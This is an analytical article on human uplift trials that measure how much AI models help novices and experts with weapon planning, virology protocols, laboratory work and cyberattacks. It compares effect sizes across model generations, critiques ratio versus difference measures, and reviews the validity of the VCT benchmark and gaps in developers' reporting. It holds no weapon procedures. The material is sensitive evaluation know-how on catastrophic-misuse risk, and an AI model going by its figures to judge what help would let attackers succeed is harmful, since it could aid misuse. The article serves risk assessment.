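Luca Righetti, the Active Site co-author who proposed six-monthly trials in the post for METR, suggests that each trial cover several models. Developers would still use benchmarks to test individual models between trials, because they often have only days or weeks after finishing a model to decide how to release it. The trials would show whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people could do. At the first trial's price of $1.9 million, two a year would cost $3.8 million, which AI companies could share or governments could fund.

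Regular trials of the same size would detect a large jump in uplift but not slow growth. If Active Site ran five trials over two years, each with 153 people and the same tasks, the series would have 80% power to detect a steady rise in uplift totaling about 17 percentage points for completing the core tasks. On a graded score, the detectable rise would be about 0.57 standard deviations. The series could detect a quick rise after years of success rates near zero, but it would miss a slow rise from 6% to 12%.

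Keeping one old model in every trial would show how much of any change came from better models and how much from more experienced users. Righetti also raises the possibility of a continuous trial, in which researchers keep recruiting people as new models appear. This would shorten the wait for results, but each model would still need enough participants for a useful comparison.

Between trials, researchers could reanalyse old ones, as Rodriguez and colleagues did with the Active Site transcripts. Reanalysis needs no new volunteers and can quickly show whether a new model gives better advice, which would help researchers choose the models most worth testing with people.

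Righetti acknowledges that the proposal works only if a developer can strengthen safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company can strengthen safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded the files, so the trial would have to come before release.

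## Comparing effect sizes across model generations

Most of the trials were too small to show growth on their own, but together they might show a pattern. The table orders the controlled trials by the release date of their models. Scores are percentages and differences are percentage points unless the task column gives another scale. A dash marks a figure missing from the researchers' main account.

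| Model | Participants | Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, safeguards off (2023) | 50 experts | Five attack stages, accuracy out of 10 | – | – | – | +0.88 | −0.2 to 1.9 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 50 students | Five attack stages, accuracy out of 10 | – | – | – | +0.25 | – |
| RAND's LLMs A and B (2023) | 12 teams of three | Attack plan, out of 9 | 3.52 | 3.30 | 0.94 | −0.22 | −1.2 to 0.8 |
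| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 31 novices | Phases of a cyberattack | 26% | 31% | 1.22 | +6 | −6 to 17 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 31 experts | Phases of a cyberattack | – | – | 0.94 | – | – |
| o1 (2024) | 10 novices | Laboratory pilot, first attempt | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | +40 | −16 to 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | Novices, number – | Weapon plan | – | – | 1.53 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | PhDs, number – | Virology protocol, out of 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.32 | +0.10 | – |
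| Several, including o3 (to mid-2025) | 57 novices | Biology questions and other tasks | 5% | 17% | 3.5 | +12 | 7 to 22 |
| Several, including o3 (to mid-2025) | 15 novices | Long-Form Virology | 58% | 53% | 0.92 | −5 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | About 18 novices | Weapon plan | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | +17 | 0 to 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 18 novices | Weapon plan | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | +38 | 20 to 56 |
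| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | PhDs, number – | Virology protocol, out of 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.82 | +0.23 | – |
| Several, including o3 and Opus 4 (mid-2025) | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 | −9.9 to 6.9 |
| Several, including o3 and Opus 4 (mid-2025) | 153 novices | Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | +14 | −2 to 29 |
| Several, including GPT-5 (to August 2025) | Novices, number – | Easiest of three cyberattacks | – | – | – | +18 | – |
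| Several, including GPT-5 (to August 2025) | Technical, number – | Easiest of three cyberattacks | – | – | – | +5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 21 PhDs | Virology protocol, out of 1 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.97 | +0.33 | – |
| Amazon's model (probably late 2025) | 139 novices | Biological attack plan | – | – | – | Not "material" | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 (to February 2026) | 20 PhDs | Novel biological workflows | – | – | About 2 | – | – |
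| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 PhDs | Virology protocol, critical failures out of 18 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 0.57 | −5.0 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 PhDs | Virology protocol, critical failures out of 18 | 11.6 | 4.3 | 0.37 | −7.3 | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 10 chemists | Plan for a novel chemical agent | – | – | – | "Significant" | – |

Most of the intervals are calculated from published scores. The calculation for GPT-4 assumes that the experts' gain only just reached significance without a correction, and those for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 assume that Anthropic's margins are 95% confidence intervals. For protocols scored out of 1, the control score is the AI group's score divided by Anthropic's ratio. The figure of 11.6 critical failures for the later control group comes from a wiki entry.

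### Reading the table one task at a time

For weapon plans, the ratio rises from 0.94 with 2023 models to 1.53, 1.70 and 2.53 with successive Claude models, though only the three Claude results share a task. Amazon's later null result doesn't fit this pattern, but the model it tested was probably weaker in biology and seems to have had its safeguards on.

Protocols show growth too. The ratio rises from 1.32 to 1.82 and then 1.97, and critical failures later fall from 6.6 to 4.3.

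The other tasks provide much less evidence. The laboratory ratio falls from 3.0 in the o1 pilot to 0.79 for the core tasks a year later, but the pilot had ten people, an easier task and an interval wide enough to fit almost any result. In cyber, novices' gain rises from 6 points to 18, but Meta and RAND counted success differently. Effects therefore appear to grow in the two series where one company repeated a task, but no one has repeated the other tasks closely enough to check whether their effects grow too.

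The ratio varies widely by task even when the models are roughly constant. Claude Opus 4 was available in both of Anthropic's series, in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, and for part of the trial by Zhang and colleagues. With models of that generation, the ratio was 3.5 for biology questions and related tasks, 2.53 for weapon plans, 1.82 for protocols, 1.25 for cell culture and 0.79 for the core laboratory sequence. By comparison, the largest increase between two Claude models on the same task was only about 1.5-fold, from 1.70 to 2.53. A plot of the ratios by date that doesn't separate the tasks would therefore mostly reflect which tasks researchers chose.

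### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

Two rows from the table are enough to show the problem:

| Trial | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions and other tasks, several models | 5% | 17% | 3.5 | 12 points |
| Weapon plans, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | 38 points |

The models helped more with the biology tasks when measured by ratio, but Opus 4 helped three times as much with weapon plans when measured by absolute difference. The two measures disagree because the control groups had different scores. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 4 when the control group scores 25%, but it can reach 20 when the control group scores 5%. If the control group on the biology tasks had scored 10% and the AI group had still gained 12 points, the ratio would have been 2.2, lower than the ratio for Opus 4.

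A low control score also makes the ratio sensitive to small changes in that score. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, a ratio of 5.4. If the control group had scored three percentage points higher, the ratio would have fallen to 3.4, while the same increase in the AI group would have raised it only to 6.0.

The choice between ratio and difference matters most when someone applies a trial's result to real attackers, who would probably start from a much lower chance of success than trial participants. If that chance were 1%, applying the ratio of 2.53 would give about 2.5% with a model's help, while applying the difference of 38 points would give 39%. None of the trials shows which measure, if either, stays constant as tasks get harder.

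Effect sizes are also hard to compare when some studies count failures instead of successes. People with Mythos Preview made 63% fewer critical failures than the control group. They avoided 13.7 of the 18 possible failures, while the control group avoided 6.4, so the same result can be expressed as a ratio of 2.1. Both figures are correct, but neither is comparable to a ratio of rubric scores, such as Opus 4.5's 1.97.

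Anthropic has also published a measure called "raw uplift", with a threshold of 0.8 in the Opus 4 planning trial. Ho and Berg suggest that it is the gain divided by the AI group's score, so 0.8 would not mean a gain of 80 percentage points. This fits Anthropic's fivefold threshold, for which the formula gives (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8, and the two thresholds would then be equivalent. By this measure, Opus 4 scored 0.60.

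### How effects could rise without better models

Removing safeguards could explain part of the rise in the effect on planning, from 0.94 in RAND's trial to 2.53 in Anthropic's. It is unclear how much, because no published trial has given comparable groups the same model with and without its safeguards.

Longer deadlines can also enlarge an effect. Zhang and colleagues asked participants for their best answer at regular intervals. On most task sets, participants with models kept improving, while the scores of those without barely changed. If the researchers had stopped everyone early, they would have found a smaller effect with the same models. But more time doesn't always favour the AI group. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the control group also did better when the deadline doubled, and on Long-Form Virology the AI group's scores fell slightly over time.

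Changes in who takes part are harder to adjust for, because it isn't clear whether they raise or lower the measured effect. In its chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people benefited more from the model if they had more expertise and were better at drawing out its abilities. But several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least. One of them told Anthropic that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to spot errors outside one's own field.

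Participants have also become more used to AI. Gupta and colleagues report that Amazon tried to balance experience with language models across its three groups, which helps when comparing those groups but not when comparing the trial with one from another year. Anthropic's planning participants in 2025 got no advice on using the model, but Anthropic deliberately included a skilled user of language models in each team that developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5. Those teams had no control group, and even with one, a larger effect than in 2025 could have come from the extra team member.

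Graders can reward a model's writing style as well as its knowledge. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, answers written with models were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists, but were slightly less clear. Extra length could affect the score of a plan marked for completeness, though not of a multiple-choice answer. A recognisable style might also let blinded graders guess who had used a model.

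On one long virology task in Anthropic's automated tests, Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Opus 4.7 (0.77 versus 0.82). Anthropic attributes the drop to Mythos 5's shorter answers, which often left out small steps that earned points, and does not believe the newer model was less capable. A model that wrote longer answers could presumably score higher without being more capable. Answer length has less effect on counts of critical failures, because extra prose does not correct a mistake, though a longer protocol may leave out fewer essential steps.

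The comparison between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 avoids most of these problems because both groups took part in the same trial. If the 21-point gap isn't due to chance, it could be because Opus 4 is a better model. The other main explanations are that the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 and that Opus 4 may have written in a way that suited the rubric.

### How a real rise could stay hidden

A high success rate in the control group limits how large the ratio between the treatment and control groups' success rates can be. In the Active Site trial, 78% of the control group passed the pipetting task, so the ratio could not have exceeded 1.28 even if everyone using the model had passed. The limit for the cell culture task was 1.81. If future control groups do better because online videos and search engines improve, these limits will fall, and a better model could appear to help less.

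Novices may also fail to use a model's capabilities. In the Active Site trial, people in the AI group used anywhere from almost no tokens to 1.4 million over the eight weeks. All of them counted as having AI, which is the right way to measure the effect of access but understates the effect of use. If a model raised success by 15 percentage points among those who used it, and a third of the group ignored it, the measured gain would be only 10 points. A better model would not change the result for the people who ignored it.

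Even active users can miss much of the benefit. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave over-optimistic plans but readily revised them when challenged. People who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A novice who never questions a plan may be left with flaws the model could have corrected.

When nobody succeeds, as on Scale AI's DNA-ordering task, neither the ratio nor the difference can show progress. Scoring partial progress helps only if the milestones fall at stages where people differ. Most of the milestones Hong and colleagues registered came late in the work, so they could not distinguish people who made real early progress from people who made hardly any.

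### Internet only, or last year's model

Uplift studies can measure the total effect of AI by giving the control group only the internet, or the effect of a new release by giving the control group last year's model. Anthropic's planning trial allows both comparisons. Participants with Opus 4 scored 38 points higher than those with only the internet (2.53 times as high) and 21 points higher than those with Sonnet 4 (1.5 times as high).

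The total effect is the right measure for testing the two explanations of why attacks have not happened, because both concern how AI as a whole has changed an attacker's chances. The added effect is more relevant to a decision about one release, because an attacker who can already use last year's models gains only the difference between them and the new one.

Measuring only the added effect can hide a large cumulative gain. If each of five releases raises the success rate by 10% over the one before, the total increase is 61%, but no developer who tests only against the latest rival model will measure it. An internet-only comparison avoids this problem if the internet stays roughly the same, but the internet has changed. The control groups in the Scale AI and Active Site trials, which had to avoid AI search summaries, represent an internet that most people no longer use.

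Developers define uplift against different baselines. Anthropic compares against the tools of 2023, so its baseline stays fixed as models improve. Gupta and colleagues define uplift as the gain over what people can achieve with "other publicly available research or tools". By 2026 those tools included capable open-weight models, yet Amazon's control group had only a traditional search engine. Giving the control group the best open-weight model would have fitted that definition better, and the measured effect would probably have been smaller.

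### Do benchmark scores predict uplift?

Testing whether uplift grows with capability also requires a measure of capability. Release date is a poor measure because a small new model can be weaker than a large old one. The VCT is a better candidate, and many developers use it. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, its questions present an experiment, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The test's designers chose to test knowledge that is important in the laboratory and hard to find by searching.

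Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Anthropic updated its version of the test in September 2026, so some models have two scores:

| Model | VCT | Updated VCT | Result in a controlled trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2.0 Lite | 29% | – | Probably Amazon's: no material biological uplift |
| o3 | 43.8% | – | Tested only alongside other models |
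| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | – | 5.6 critical failures per protocol |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% | – | 6.6 critical failures per protocol |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | – | 4.3 critical failures per protocol |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% | "Significant" for chemists, no scores |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% | – |

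Small differences on this test mean little. Opus 5 scored three points higher than Mythos 5 on the old version and four points lower on the new one, though neither model had changed. Anthropic does not consider these shifts meaningful.

The evidence that VCT scores predict effects comes mainly from the protocol trial. Mythos Preview had the highest VCT score of the three Claude models with comparable figures, and its users made the fewest critical failures. But with only three models, the top scorer on an unrelated test would have a one-in-three chance of also having the best trial result. A test of designing RNA sequences ranks the models differently. Anthropic found Opus 4.5 notably worse on it than Opus 4.6, yet people using Opus 4.6 wrote no better protocols than those using Opus 4.5.

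Mythos 5 scored about the same on the VCT as Mythos Preview, but a panel from Deloitte judged it more capable overall, with more realistic and self-critical answers. The VCT may not measure these improvements, which would matter to someone who has to choose a plan, not just answer questions about one.

VCT scores are a poor guide to effect sizes across different tasks. Both o3 and Nova 2.0 Lite beat the average expert on the VCT, but trials with models that could do so found a large effect on biology questions, no material effect on biological attack plans and no clear effect on laboratory work. Anthropic still uses the expert average as its threshold for notable performance on the VCT, but every model in the table exceeds it, so it no longer distinguishes between them.

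Even on the VCT, where the questions are already written down, people got only part of the benefit the models could provide. Novices in the Scale AI trial gained about 58% of what they could have gained by copying o3's answers, though this comparison is rough because participants used several models.

People using a model in a laboratory have to write their own questions. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. A beginner whose cells are dying, for example, may be able to tell the model only that something looks wrong.

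The model's own score on the trial task, marked with the same rubric, would probably be a more useful predictor. Anthropic measured this for Mythos Preview, and the model scored close to the biologists who used it. One comparison cannot establish a relationship, but this method removes the uncertainty of using one task to predict performance on another. It can't be used for laboratory work, which a chatbot cannot do alone.

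### What developers leave out

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025 for the research group Epoch AI. They found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model that does badly on these benchmarks probably adds little risk, but a high score might mean either that the model is dangerous or that the test is poor. In one widely used benchmark, for example, models look for errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could download the correct version.

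They considered the VCT more informative than the other common benchmarks and objected when Anthropic called it saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart. Anthropic pointed out that models had passed the expert average, but the best score at the time was only 43.8%, which left room for improvement, and later scores reached 59%.

Ho and Berg's main complaint was that companies often gave too little detail for anyone to tell what a test measured. Some omissions may keep dangerous information from spreading, but that can't justify leaving out the range of possible scores, how hard the testers tried to get the best from the model, or whether the testers were experts. Ho and Berg also noted that companies have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing to show whether they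 had done such evaluations.

Companies that did publish tended to test only their own models. OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Without a common trial, a trend is very hard to measure, because differences between companies' models are mixed up with differences in how the companies tested them.

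Ho and Berg also thought the evaluations failed to address sceptics' arguments about hands-on skill and access to laboratories. The Active Site trial has since tested hands-on skill, but not access. Ho and Berg concluded that the evidence did not show that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But because the evidence could not rule this out either, they thought Anthropic was largely right to add safeguards to Opus 4.

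Other reviewers have found similar gaps. According to Gupta and colleagues, the team behind the STREAM reporting standard found that no model report met all its criteria for chemical and biological evaluations. Reporting is also incomplete in the comparison table, where 14 of the 23 results have no interval and nine have no control score. Eight of the 14 results without an interval are Anthropic's, partly because it has published more trials than anyone else.

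Publishing the control group's score, the size of each group and the standard deviation would fix most of this without revealing anything about how to make a weapon. If some details are dangerous, a company can show them to an outsider instead. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* cites a precedent, SecureBio's assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports.
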